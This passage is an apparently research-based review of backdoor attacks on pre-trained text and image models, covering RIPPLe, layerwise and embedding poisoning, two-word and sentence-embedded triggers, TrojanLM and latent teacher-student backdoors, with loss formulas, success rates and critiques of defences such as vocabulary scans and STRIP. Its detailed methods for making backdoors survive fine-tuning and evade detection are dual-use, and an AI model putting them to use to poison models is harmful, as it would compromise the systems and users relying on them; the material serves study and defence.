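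The baseline's 97.1%, though much higher, probably doesn't come from a backdoor. A model that labeled every email legitimate would have a macro F1 of about 41 if 70% of the test emails were legitimate, and the baseline scored 41.0. Spam with the trigger passed this filter because nearly all spam did, and no victim would deploy such a filter.

With Lingspam as the proxy, RIPPLES had a slightly higher flip rate (60.5%) than with the real data, but the clean score fell from 99.0 to 68.8, which a victim would notice as soon as they tested the filter. A filter this inaccurate may also let spam through without any trigger. Kurita and colleagues don't report how often it did, so we don't know how much of the flip rate came from the backdoor. They also chose the penalty's weight for spam using held-out Enron emails, which an attacker with only a proxy would not have, so even this poor result somewhat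 overstates how well the attack would work.

On spam, RIPPLe produced an accurate filter without a backdoor, while the baseline's filter let almost everything through. The penalty probably doesn't explain this difference, because its weight for spam was so small that it can hardly have influenced training unless the gradients were very large. The two may have trained for different lengths of time. A table in the paper's appendix lists 1,250 steps for the baseline and 5,000 for RIPPLe, although the accompanying text gives 5,000 for the baseline too.

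Kurita and colleagues conjecture that spam is difficult because it contains strong signals that the backdoor has to outweigh, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. They did not test this idea, and it can't be the whole explanation. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) describes a different attack that needs no examples from the victim's task. It reached success rates above 90% on Enron emails with BERT, and the clean score stayed near 99%. Part of the difficulty must therefore come from how RIPPLe plants the backdoor. Embedding surgery raised RIPPLe's success rate on spam from 0.4% to 57.8%, even though its replacement words for legitimate email looked unpromising.

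### The victim's learning rate

Kurita and colleagues then changed the victim's settings one at a time, using RIPPLES on film reviews with full data knowledge. The flip rate stayed at 100% when they added a very small weight decay, and fell to 99.7% when they reduced the batch size from 32 to 8. They count the smaller batch among the changes that weaken the backdoor, but a drop of 0.3 points is only one or two sentences. When they raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the flip rate fell to 65.0%. With the smaller batch and the higher learning rate together it was 63.1%, so the learning rate accounts for nearly all of the drop.

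The backdoor survived when the smaller batch quadrupled the number of updates to about 25,000, with each step still small. It did not survive the original number of updates when the steps were two and a half times as large. This fits the derivation of RIPPLe, which holds only for small steps.

Another possible cause is the mismatch between the victim's learning rate and the lower one the attacker had trained with. Kurita and colleagues tested this by running RIPPLES again with the victim's higher learning rate and smaller batches. The flip rate hardly changed, going from 63.1% to 60.2% with the victim's data, from 50.0% to 53.1% with Yelp, and from 55.8% to 56.7% with Amazon. Clean accuracy fell below 89%. With IMDb the attacker's training diverged, and the resulting classifier flipped every label but had a clean accuracy of 50.9%. That is the share of positive sentences in the standard development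 set, so the classifier had evidently learned to call everything positive. An attacker who guesses the victim's learning rate therefore gains almost nothing, because the damage to the backdoor comes from the size of the victim's steps.

Later work also found that the learning rate matters. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that it was the only training setting with a pronounced effect on such attacks, and Li and colleagues reported that RIPPLe without embedding surgery became even less effective at still higher rates.

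Kurita and colleagues suggest that victims could protect themselves by choosing a learning rate just below the point where training diverges. But on film reviews, the higher rate and smaller batches lowered unpoisoned BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%. A victim who compares several learning rates and keeps the most accurate model, which is common practice, would probably choose the lower rate and keep the backdoor. The protection is also incomplete. On toxic posts under the same harsher settings, RIPPLES still flipped 100% of labels with the victim's data, 91.3% with Twitter and 81.7% with Jigsaw, compared with 13.9% for an unpoisoned model. XLNet lost more of its backdoor on film reviews, with flip rates of 28% to 40% against 12.9% for an unpoisoned model, but unpoisoned XLNet's accuracy also fell from 93.9% to 85.4%. Victims could not use the defence for spam, because BERT's training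 diverged at any rate above 0.00002.

### Which half of the attack did the work?

The harsher settings spread the methods apart, so Kurita and colleagues used them to test the parts of the attack separately. These are the label flip rates for film reviews, where unpoisoned BERT has a rate of 6.3%:

| Attack | Victim's data | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain poisoned training | 39.5 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 14.7 |
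| RIPPLe | 50.5 | 29.6 | 14.3 | 10.3 |
| Embedding surgery only | 38.6 | 30.1 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
| Surgery, then plain poisoned training | 50.7 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 57.2 |
| RIPPLe, then surgery | 34.9 | 25.7 | 38.0 | 35.3 |
| Surgery, then RIPPLe (RIPPLES) | 63.1 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 55.8 |

With Yelp and Amazon, RIPPLe without surgery flipped fewer labels than plain poisoned training. In these cases the penalty weakened the backdoor but raised clean accuracy, by four points with Yelp and eight with Amazon. This could happen if the proxy's gradient often pointed in a different direction from the victim's, although two cases aren't enough to establish the cause.

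Embedding surgery without any poisoned training flipped at least 30% of labels. It averaged about 33%, as did surgery after RIPPLe. Surgery before plain training averaged 44%, and surgery before RIPPLe (RIPPLES) averaged 55%. Kurita and colleagues describe surgery and RIPPLe as complementary, with surgery providing a good starting point for RIPPLe. The averages support this, but plain training after surgery did slightly better than RIPPLES with Amazon. Most of the resilience under domain shift came from the surgery.

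### Company names as triggers

Kurita and colleagues also poisoned BERT using the names of five technology companies (Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia) as triggers instead of nonsense fragments. With full data knowledge and the milder fine-tuning settings, RIPPLES flipped every negative film review sentence that contained one of the names, and clean accuracy was 92%. They warn that a company could use this to make sentiment classifiers favour it. Nobody would have to insert a trigger, because people writing about the company would use its name anyway.

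The experiment makes this easier than it would be in practice. Film reviews seldom mention Splunk or Salesforce, so the victim's fine-tuning barely changes the embeddings of these names. A company would benefit most from a backdoor in a classifier of business news or product reviews, but the victim's training data for such a classifier would contain the company's name many times, often in negative sentences. Fine-tuning could overwrite the backdoor, as with any common trigger word. Kurita and colleagues did not test this case.

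### Searching the vocabulary for triggers

RIPPLe's triggers are rare words that flip many labels, and these properties make them detectable as well as helping them survive. Ordinary words that flip many labels, such as "great" in a film review, are usually common. Kurita and colleagues therefore propose inserting every word in the model's vocabulary into a set of sample texts, measuring how often each one flips the label, and plotting that rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. For film reviews and toxic posts, the triggers formed a visible group, with much higher flip rates than other rare words.

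The triggers stood out less on spam because the attack worked less well there. A trigger that flips 58% of labels is closer to the other words on the plot than one that flips every label. The attack also used 30 triggers per example, so an auditor who inserts one copy of each word into a long email would probably see an even smaller effect. The scan is therefore best at finding the strongest backdoors and could miss a weaker one that is still useful to a spammer.

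The scan needs labels, so an auditor who wants to check a model before anyone adapts it must first fine-tune it on some task. If that task differs from the attacker's, the trigger may not flip any predictions. Kurita and colleagues tested only models poisoned with full data knowledge, and they scanned each model on the task for which they had poisoned it. They plotted the results but gave no threshold for suspicion or count of false alarms.

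Embedding surgery may leave a trace that an auditor could find without running the classifier. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* points out that the replaced embeddings may arouse suspicion, and it would be odd for a meaningless fragment to have an embedding like that of "excellent". An attacker can make the word-by-word scan much harder by requiring two fragments to appear together. Scanning the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary is manageable, but they form more than 450 million pairs. Kurita and colleagues expected attackers to adopt triggers of several words, and Li and colleagues built such triggers a year later.

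## How did later attacks on text classifiers make the backdoor harder to erase or find?

Fine-tuning with a high learning rate erased much of RIPPLe's backdoor, and a scan of the vocabulary could expose its trigger words. In 2021, Li and colleagues addressed the first problem by planting the backdoor in the layers that fine-tuning changes least, and the second by using triggers made of two words, neither of which activates the backdoor alone. Other attacks from the same period changed only the trigger word's embedding, or hid ordinary trigger words in fluent sentences. All of these attacks still depend on the downstream task, but in different ways.

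### Poisoning every layer

BERT-base has 12 layers, each of which computes a new vector for every word fragment and for a special marker at the start of the text. The classification layer takes the marker's final vector as input, so the fine-tuning loss depends on that vector. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers most, while the lower layers keep more general knowledge about the input. Plain poisoned training and RIPPLe also compute their losses from the final vector. Li and colleagues argue that these attacks therefore leave the backdoor mainly in the upper layers, where the victim's fine-tuning overwrites it.

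Their method, layerwise weight poisoning, attaches one shared classification layer F_c to the marker's vector after every layer. Let Hⁱ be that vector after layer i for a clean text and Ĥⁱ the vector for the same text with the trigger. Y is the true label and Yᵀ the target class. The attacker minimises

$$L=\sum_{i}\Big[L_P\big(F_c(\hat H^{i}),\,Y^{T}\big)+L_{FT}\big(F_c(H^{i}),\,Y\big)\Big]$$

The paper's formula swaps H and Ĥ. As printed, it would train the model to put clean texts in the target class and classify triggered texts correctly, so the swap must be a mistake.

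The output of layer i depends only on layers 1 to i, so the weights of layer 1 affect all 12 terms of the sum, while those of layer 12 affect only one. The lower layers therefore have to learn to respond to the trigger themselves. Li and colleagues left out RIPPLe's inner-product penalty but note that an attacker could add it at every layer.

To see where the backdoor ended up, they compared triggered texts with the same texts containing a different meaningless fragment, and measured the distance between the marker's vectors. In a classifier built from a RIPPLe-poisoned model, the vectors hardly differed in the lower layers, while in the layerwise model they differed from the first layers on. Fine-tuning had still weakened the backdoor in the top few layers, where the label flip rate was lower.

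### The retest at a high learning rate

Kurita and colleagues had suggested that victims choose a learning rate just below the point where training diverges. Li and colleagues tested film-review classifiers with a learning rate of 0.0001, twice the highest rate usually used for BERT. They inserted one trigger per text, with "negative" as the target class. The table gives label flip rates in percent.

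| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Unpoisoned BERT | Plain poisoned training | RIPPLe without surgery | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |

On SST-2 with the victim's own data, the layerwise backdoor flipped 56.5% of labels, about 48 points more than an unpoisoned model. RIPPLe flipped 18.0% and plain poisoning 12.0%, so little of either backdoor was left. The layerwise classifier's clean accuracy was 89.5%, three points below the unpoisoned model's and 1.5 below RIPPLe's.

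However, Li and colleagues ran RIPPLe without embedding surgery, which they considered an unfair comparison because it alters embeddings directly. In Kurita and colleagues' experiments, surgery provided most of the resilience when the attacker had only proxy data. The retest therefore shows that layerwise poisoning outlasts the penalty alone, but it did not test the full attack, RIPPLES. Layerwise poisoning was also less successful than RIPPLe in a film-review benchmark that Cheng and colleagues compiled, partly from published figures, with a success rate of 90.1% against 100%.

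The gain nearly vanished when the victim used IMDb and the attacker had only SST-2, with a flip rate of 15.0%, about six points above an unpoisoned model's. Text length probably explains much of this. IMDb reviews average about 230 words and SST-2 training examples about ten, so a single trigger makes up a far smaller part of an IMDb review. When Li and colleagues inserted ten triggers per review, the layerwise attack's flip rate rose to 55.7%, compared with 37.0% for plain poisoning and 17.5% for RIPPLe. An attacker can repeat the trigger, but this makes the text look stranger.

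Layerwise poisoning requires the same knowledge of the task and the same kind of labelled data as RIPPLe. Attacks such as NeuBA and BadPre try to avoid these requirements by inserting the backdoor at the pre-training stage.

### Changing a single word vector

A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning if it sits in weights that training on the victim's data doesn't update. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) changed only the embedding of one rare trigger word, which in BERT-base is 768 of about 110 million parameters.

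Embedding surgery gives the trigger the average embedding of ten words that suggest the target class. Embedding poisoning instead finds a vector by training. The attacker starts with a working classifier, inserts the trigger at random positions in many texts, and computes the loss for classifying them all as the target class. Only the trigger's embedding e changes:

$$e \leftarrow e-\alpha\,\nabla_e L,\qquad e \leftarrow e\,\frac{\lVert e_{\text{original}}\rVert}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

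The first step lowers the loss, with α as the learning rate. The second restores the vector's original length so that an unusual length doesn't reveal the attack. Until somebody trains the classifier further, its output for any text without the trigger doesn't change, so the attacker doesn't need clean examples to protect clean accuracy.

Embedding poisoning also lets the attacker use general text in place of task data. Yang and colleagues justify this with a nearly self-evident theorem that if the trigger forces the target class in every possible sequence of words, it will also do so in the victim's texts. Because training on every sequence is impossible, they used 20,000 passages from Wikipedia. On a finished SST-2 classifier, the resulting trigger succeeded 100% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed at 92.55%. Plain poisoned training on the same passages succeeded 81.5% of the time and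 lowered clean accuracy to 62.4%. Embedding poisoning with Wikipedia text also reached success rates of 98.6% on an IMDb classifier and 99.9% on an Amazon reviews classifier.

The passages had to be at least about as long as the victim's texts. With passages of under 50 words, the attack worked on SST-2 but not reliably on IMDb or Amazon reviews. Real task data could fail for the same reason. A vector trained on SST-2 sentences had a 73.1% success rate on Amazon reviews, well below that of the vector trained on long Wikipedia passages.

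Cheng and colleagues include the Wikipedia version in their discussion of task-agnostic attacks, but the attacker can do without task data only because they already have the finished classifier. An attacker who releases a pre-trained model must first build a substitute classifier, which requires knowing the task's labels and having examples of the task.

Yang and colleagues tested the Wikipedia version only on finished classifiers. When they let a victim fine-tune the poisoned model, they used task or proxy data, with the following success rates:

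| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Plain poisoned training | RIPPLES | Embedding poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 94.2 | 99.5 | 100 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 98.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 34.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 |

Changing one embedding vector therefore worked as well as the full RIPPLES attack, which changes the whole model, and it did less damage to clean accuracy. On IMDb, clean accuracy was about 93.5% after embedding poisoning and 88.6% after RIPPLES, compared with 93.4% for an unpoisoned model. Yang and colleagues didn't compare learning rates in this test, so the results don't show how the attack would fare at the rate Li and colleagues used. A higher learning rate would hardly move the rare trigger's embedding, but it would cause larger changes in the layers that process it.

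Embedding poisoning is hard to notice from a model's accuracy, but it is easy to find by scanning the vocabulary, because the trigger is a single rare word that makes the model assign almost every text to one class. Yang and colleagues themselves recommend such a scan.

### Triggers made of two words

Li and colleagues wanted a trigger that such a scan would miss. Their backdoor activates only when "cf" and "bb" both appear. In their example, the model still gives a favourable review a 98% probability of being positive after "cf" is inserted. With both fragments inserted, it rates the review negative with 99% confidence, even though two other words separate them.

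The attacker has to train this behaviour explicitly. Li and colleagues add texts that contain only one fragment, keep their true labels, and include a third loss term at every layer. With H̃ⁱ for the vector of such a text, the corrected formula is

$$L=\sum_i\Big[L_P\big(F_c(\hat H^i),Y^T\big)+L_{FT}\big(F_c(\tilde H^i),Y\big)+L_{FT}\big(F_c(H^i),Y\big)\Big]$$

As in the simpler formula, the printed version has the clean and triggered symbols swapped.

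A scan for single words now finds nothing, so the auditor has to try pairs. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and if the order doesn't matter, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{30{,}000\times 29{,}999}{2}=449{,}985{,}000$$

or about 450 million. This is some 15,000 times as many tests as for single words. Suppose the auditor inserts each candidate into 100 sample texts and can classify 1,000 texts a second. The single words take 50 minutes, and the pairs take about 17 months.

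That figure assumes the auditor doesn't know which words to try first. Li and colleagues used the same sort of rare fragments as Kurita and colleagues, so an auditor could start with those. The 1,000 rarest vocabulary entries form only 499,500 pairs, which would take about 14 hours to test at the same speed. The attacker can respond by using more common words or by adding a third word. Adding a third word raises the number of combinations in the full vocabulary to about 4.5 trillion.

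Adding a second trigger word made the backdoor slightly weaker on film reviews, with flip rates one to nine points lower than for single words. It made the backdoor stronger in spam filters, which Li and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.00005. For Enron emails, the flip rate rose from 48.4% to 72.4% when the attacker had the victim's data, and from 2.4% to 32.2% when the attacker had only Lingspam. The macro F1 score stayed near 99 in both cases. Li and colleagues suspect that the model has to learn a connection between the two words, which fine-tuning doesn't easily erase. A simpler possibility is that each email contained twice as many trigger fragments, but so did the film reviews, where the second word didn't help.

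Two stray fragments are also easier to notice in the text. In the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, the layerwise attack with its combined trigger added more grammatical errors than any other attack on pre-trained models that they compared, and about twice as many as RIPPLe. The combined trigger is thus harder to find by inspecting the model but easier to find by inspecting the inputs, and a victim can do both. Attackers have since applied the idea to large language models. The survey *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* describes a backdoor by Huang and colleagues that places one part of the trigger in the instruction and another in the user's query, and also uses training examples that teach the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

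### Triggers inside natural sentences

The TrojanLM attack was designed to evade people and software that look for odd text. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used ordinary words as triggers and placed them in a complete sentence that fits the surrounding text. To write these sentences, they trained the language model GPT-2 on two million pairs of neighbouring sentences to work given words into a sentence that suits its context. Given a text about a popular television series and the words "Alice" and "Bob", it wrote that Alice's boyfriend Bob was a great fit for the series. Human raters gave such sentences an average of 3.84 out of 5 for fluency, about the same as real sentences (3.77).

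Ordinary words turn up in innocent texts, so the attacker can require two of them to set off the backdoor. This depends on the same kind of counterexamples as the two-fragment trigger. Without counterexamples, a BERT classifier for toxic comments was right about only 57% of texts that contained one word of a noun-and-verb pair, and an XLNet classifier about 20%. With them, the figures were 94% and 98%. In some experiments, the attackers made the backdoor respond when exactly one of the two words was present, but this worked less well. When the aim was to pass toxic comments off as harmless, the model still misjudged more than half of the texts that should not have set off the backdoor.

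TrojanLM trains the two parts of the classifier differently so that the backdoor survives fine-tuning. The language model f learns from clean and triggered texts, with extra weight on the triggered ones. The temporary classification layer g learns only from clean texts, and the attacker discards it before releasing f. If g also learned from triggered texts, part of the backdoor might end up in g and be discarded with it. Training g only on clean texts also imitates how the victim will train the classifier.

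Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Wikipedia comments, with both toxic and harmless as target labels. Comments with an added trigger sentence received the attacker's label 91% to 99% of the time when the victim trained only a new classification layer, and 86% to 97% of the time when the victim fine-tuned the whole model. The classifier's ability to separate toxic from harmless comments hardly changed. Some of the successes may not be due to the backdoor, because an added sentence can change what a comment means. In a separate test, people changed their verdict on 16% of comments after the insertion. The results don't include how often an unpoisoned model misjudges comments with the same sentences added.

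The benefit of putting the trigger in a sentence depends on the trigger. For single nouns in BERT, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time with a sentence, and 49% or 71% of the time, depending on the direction, when the attackers inserted the noun into the text at random. For toxic comments with a two-word trigger, random insertion worked as well as a sentence.

TrojanLM's sentences were more useful against detection. One test used STRIP, a defence that mixes a suspicious input with another text and checks whether the prediction stays unusually confident, as it would if a trigger dominated the mixture. It was set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean inputs. With BERT, STRIP caught 90% to 95% of harmless comments with randomly inserted words, but only 44% to 56% of those with TrojanLM's sentences. With XLNet the advantage was unreliable, and on toxic comments STRIP caught the sentences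 more often than the random words in all three settings.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted Neural Cleanse, a defence for image models that uses gradients to construct a trigger, so the defender doesn't have to search through pairs of words. The defender trains an embedding that flips as many labels as possible, then looks up the words closest to it. For noun-and-verb triggers inserted at random in BERT, one of the trigger words was among the ten closest in 75% of cases, compared with 19% for TrojanLM. A large number of combinations is therefore weak protection by itself, and TrojanLM's natural sentences and counterexamples made more difference here.

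TrojanLM needs either a sample of the victim's task data, as small as 2.5%, or data from a similar task. When tweets stood in for Wikipedia comments, 90% to 97% of attacks succeeded, but the victim in that test trained only the classification layer and so could not overwrite the backdoor. In question answering, the backdoor makes the system pick its answer from the inserted sentence. With news articles in place of Wikipedia passages, at least 95.8% of these attacks succeeded, but the share of exactly correct answers on clean passages fell from 80% to about 59%, which a user would notice.

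They then considered an attacker who knows only that the victim will choose one of two tasks, and trained a single BERT model for both. When the victim again trained only the new layer, the attack succeeded 93% to 97% of the time in question answering. In toxicity detection, attempts to make harmless comments look toxic succeeded only 44% to 50% of the time, compared with about 95% or more for a model the attacker had prepared for that task alone.

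## How does a latent backdoor pass from a teacher model to a student model?

Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor targets a class that the released teacher model lacks, such as a particular person in a face recogniser. The attacker changes the teacher so that any image with the trigger produces almost the same internal features as a photograph of the target person. The backdoor is still incomplete, because none of the teacher's outputs represents that person. A victim completes it by building a student model from the teacher that includes that person as a class.

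The slides for the conference talk *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019) illustrate the attack with a doctoral student who wants her thesis approved. Her department plans to install a face recognition system built from a public teacher model. She plants a backdoor for her supervisor's face in the teacher model. Years later, she shows the trigger to the department's system, which identifies her as her supervisor.

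The attacker can also plant backdoors for several people at once. Before an election, for example, the attacker might target leading politicians in case one of them becomes president and the White House adds the new president to its face recogniser. The victim's name for the class doesn't matter. *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020) points out that a backdoor for Elon Musk works whether the student's label is "Musk" or "Tesla Founder", as long as the photographs show the same man.

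### Features instead of labels

The latent backdoor links the trigger to the features at an internal layer of the teacher, which the victim keeps when building the student. The victim discards the teacher's output layer, and with it an ordinary backdoor, which links the trigger to an output label.

Some of the same researchers had already used this idea without a backdoor. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang, Yao and colleagues attacked students of public teacher models by adding small perturbations to one person's photograph until its features at a chosen layer of the teacher matched those of another person's. A student that had copied the teacher's layers up to that point then mistook the first person for the second. *Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2019) explains that this works if the victim freezes those layers or changes them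 only slightly. The latent backdoor also changes the teacher's weights, so that a single pattern works on any image.

The other idea is to plant the trigger in layers that the victim will freeze. Yao and colleagues use two numbers for this, both counted from the input. K is the number of layers that the victim freezes. K_t is the layer at which the attacker matches the features. These were their values in the four main experiments:

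| Student's task | Layers in the teacher | Trigger planted at layer K_t | Layers frozen, K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| US traffic signs | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Faces | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Irises | 16 | 15 | 15 |

For a given image, the features at layer K_t depend only on the weights of layers 1 to K_t. If K_t is no larger than K, the student keeps all these weights unchanged, so every image has the same features at that layer in the student as in the teacher. If K_t is larger than K, the victim retrains layer K_t and possibly some layers below it, so the features change.

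The attacker has to choose K_t before the victim chooses K. A low K_t is safer for the attacker because the backdoor can survive even if the victim freezes fewer layers. According to *SNIFF*, users often retrain only the last layer when the new task is very similar to the old one. Tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended this at the time. In that case, the attacker can choose any layer except the last. If the victim fine-tunes the whole model, K is zero and no K_t is safe.

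However, a low K_t makes the features harder to match. In these experiments, the lowest layer that worked well was either the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected layer after it. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the larger outputs of earlier layers. Layer 14 of VGG-Face outputs 4,096 numbers, while the convolutional layer before it outputs about 25,000. They suggest that an attacker with much more data and computing power might succeed at an earlier layer. They advise the attacker to find the smallest K_t for which the training converges, then tell users to freeze at least that many layers.

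### How the attacker prepares the teacher

The attack has five stages. In the first, the attacker trains the teacher model to recognise the target class by replacing its classification layer with a new one and retraining the model on images of the target and of other classes of the same kind. For the face recogniser, these were 45 photographs of the target person and about 3,000 of 31 other people. This stage matters most when the student's task is very different from the teacher's. VGG-Face had learned to recognise faces, so for the iris experiment Yao and colleagues retrained it on three images of the target's iris and about 8,000 images of other people's irises.

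Next, the attacker designs the trigger. An image x with the trigger is

$$A(x,m,\Delta)=(1-m)\circ x+m\circ\Delta$$

where ∘ multiplies matching pixels. The mask m is 1 inside the trigger's area and 0 elsewhere, so the pixels inside come from the pattern Δ and the rest come from the original image. Yao and colleagues fixed the mask as a square in the bottom right corner, covering 4% of the image, and searched for the colours inside it. Let F^{K_t}(x) be the features of x at layer K_t, X_t the target's images, and X all the attacker's images. The attacker looks for

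$$\Delta^{\text{opt}}=\arg\min_{\Delta}\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{x_t\in X_t} D\Big(F^{K_t}\big(A(x,m,\Delta)\big),\,F^{K_t}(x_t)\Big)$$

D measures the difference between two feature vectors. Yao and colleagues used the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between matching entries. The search finds a pattern that the network already responds to somewhat as it does to the target, without changing the model's weights, so the next stage starts closer to its goal. When the team skipped this search and used random colours, the attack usually failed.

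In the third stage, the attacker changes the weights to bring the features closer together. The attacker first computes a vector φ that represents the target class at layer K_t. With the mean squared error, φ is simply the average of the features of the target's images. The attacker then trains the weights θ on all the images with the loss

$$J(\theta;x,y)=\ell\big(y,F_\theta(x)\big)+\lambda\,D\Big(F_\theta^{K_t}\big(A(x,m,\Delta^{\text{opt}})\big),\,\phi_\theta\Big)$$

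The first term is the classification loss for the clean image x and its true label y, which keeps the model accurate. The second term is small when the same image with the trigger has features close to φ, and λ sets its weight. If φ is (3, 1) and a triggered image has the features (2, 2), the second term is λ × (1² + 1²)/2 = λ. If training moves the image's features to (2.9, 1.1), the term falls to 0.01λ. The subscript in φ_θ shows that the target's own features also change with the model's weights. If φ were not updated too, the triggered images would end up matching features that the target no longer has.

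Layers above K_t have no influence on the second term, so its gradient changes only the weights of the first K_t layers. This puts the backdoor in the layers that the victim is expected to freeze. The loss is much simpler than RIPPLe's because Yao and colleagues assume that the victim's training won't change the important weights at all. Attackers still plant backdoors below the classification layer. *BackWeak* (2025), which targets knowledge distillation, freezes that layer during poisoning so that the backdoor has to form in the features.

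In the fourth stage, the attacker removes the target class by putting back the teacher's original classification layer. That layer no longer quite matches the features below it, which have changed. Yao adds in the dissertation that the attacker can restore accuracy by retraining the layer on the teacher's own task. This leaves the backdoor intact, because the backdoor is in the layers below.

Yao also writes that detection methods can't find the backdoor in the teacher even if the defender knows the trigger. This is true of methods that look for a suspicious label, but seems too strong as a general claim. If triggered images have nearly the same features at layer K_t as the target's photographs, the teacher's remaining layers should also give them nearly the same scores. A defender who had the trigger could stamp it on photographs of unrelated celebrities and check whether their scores became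 similar. In practice, the defender doesn't have the trigger, which protects the attacker.

Finally, the attacker releases the model with instructions to freeze the first K layers, where K is at least K_t. The victim freezes those layers and trains a new classification layer on clean photographs, including some of the target. The new layer learns to classify features near φ as the target person, which is the connection that the backdoor lacked. Embedding surgery exploits the victim's clean training in a similar way.

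### An example with two features

Suppose layer K_t outputs only two numbers. Photographs of the target employee give the features (3, 1), and photographs of a colleague give (1, 3). An intruder's face also gives (1, 3), but with the trigger it gives (2.9, 1.1).

The victim, who has never seen the trigger, trains a classifier on photographs of the two employees. The simplest classifier uses the first feature as the target's score and the second as the colleague's. The target's photographs then score 3 for the target and 1 for the colleague. The intruder with the trigger scores 2.9 and 1.1, so the student identifies the intruder as the target. Another training run might produce different weights, such as twice the first feature minus the second for the target, and three times the second minus the first for the colleague. The scores are then 5 and 0 for the target's photographs and 4.7 and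 0.4 for the intruder, so the student still identifies the intruder as the target.

The attacker doesn't need to know which of these classifiers the victim will train, because any reasonably smooth function gives similar outputs for similar inputs. A function's Lipschitz constant L makes this precise. It limits how far the output can move for each unit of distance that the input moves. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves that if the input moves by a vector δ, then

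$$\text{new margin}\;\ge\;\text{old margin}-\sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

In the example, the triggered features differ from the target's by (−0.1, 0.1), a distance of about 0.14. The first classifier outputs the features unchanged, so its L is 1 and the margin can fall by at most √2 × 0.14 ≈ 0.2. It falls by that full amount, from 2 to 1.8, and the target still has the highest score by a wide margin.

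But the same features would not work against every classifier. Suppose the company also employs the target's twin, whose photographs give the features (2.9, 1.1). A student that can tell the twins apart needs a boundary between (3, 1) and (2.9, 1.1), and it will identify the intruder as the twin. The order of the twins' scores must reverse within a distance of 0.14, so the classifier must have either a small margin or a large L.

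### What happens when the victim retrains an earlier layer?

The trigger moves the intruder's features from (1, 3) to (2.9, 1.1), a shift of (1.9, −1.9). The weights of layers 1 to K_t produce this shift. If the victim retrains one of these layers and the shift shrinks by half, the intruder's features become (1.95, 2.05), and the first classifier above identifies the intruder as the colleague.

The target's photographs aren't affected in the same way, because they are in the victim's training data. If their features move, training adjusts the later layers to keep classifying them correctly. The data contains no triggered images, and nothing in the victim's loss keeps those images' features close to the target's.

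But retraining doesn't have to break the match. Rare trigger words often survive full fine-tuning because they have their own embeddings, but an image trigger has no weights of its own. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to the trigger and the rest of the picture, so when retraining on clean photographs changes the filters, the response to the trigger changes too. In Yao and colleagues' test with K_t at layer 14, the backdoor disappeared when the victim retrained earlier layers.

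The paper and the conference slides describe this test slightly differently. In the paper, the attack is at risk when retraining includes a layer earlier than K_t, while in the slides it is at risk when retraining includes K_t, the attacker's layer. The slides fit the definitions better, because the features at layer K_t also depend on that layer's own weights.

### Does Lemma 1 hold?

Yao and colleagues state as a lemma that if the victim freezes at least the first K_t layers and the student's labels include the target class, then "with a high probability" the latent backdoor becomes a working one. Their proof is that the frozen layers produce similar features for triggered images and photographs of the target, so the layers above, which take these features as input, will classify both similarly however the victim trains those layers.

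This is a good explanation of why the attack can work, but it isn't a proof. The twin example satisfies both of the lemma's conditions, and the attack still fails. The missing condition is that the features must match closely enough for the classifier that the victim ends up with. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general form of this condition. For ordinary Euclidean distance, a prediction is certain to stay the same if the features move by no more than

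$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

For the first classifier in the example, the guaranteed distance is 2/√2, or about 1.4, which is ten times the distance between the triggered features and the target's. An attacker can't know the margin or the Lipschitz constant L for a real student, because both depend on layers that the victim trains later. Brau and colleagues add that L is unknown for networks trained in the ordinary way, and that the quick way to estimate it, multiplying the constants of the individual layers, usually gives far too high a value. A large margin therefore guarantees nothing without a limit on L. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since a backdoor can work far beyond the guaranteed distance.

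The attacker's loss can be misleading because it averages over all the features. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of 0.14 with two features, but 6.4 with the 4,096 features at layer 14 of VGG-Face. Whether a distance of 6.4 is small depends on how far apart the student's classes are.

The proof also assumes that the match carries over to new images, although this isn't a stated condition of the lemma. The attacker computes φ from a few images of the target, but the student learns the class from the victim's photographs, which may differ in lighting, camera or age. If the features of those photographs aren't close to φ, the attacker has matched the wrong point. The trigger must also work on faces that the attacker did not use when changing the weights. Using more images, and more varied ones, makes the match more likely to hold in both cases.

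In the last step of the proof, Yao and colleagues argue that a student with high accuracy will misclassify triggered images as the target "with the same probability". But if every triggered image had exactly the features φ, the student would give them all the same label, and the attack success rate would be either 100% or 0%, whatever the student's accuracy. The results also contradict the claim. In the traffic sign experiment, the student classified 85.6% of clean images correctly, while the attack succeeded on every triggered image.

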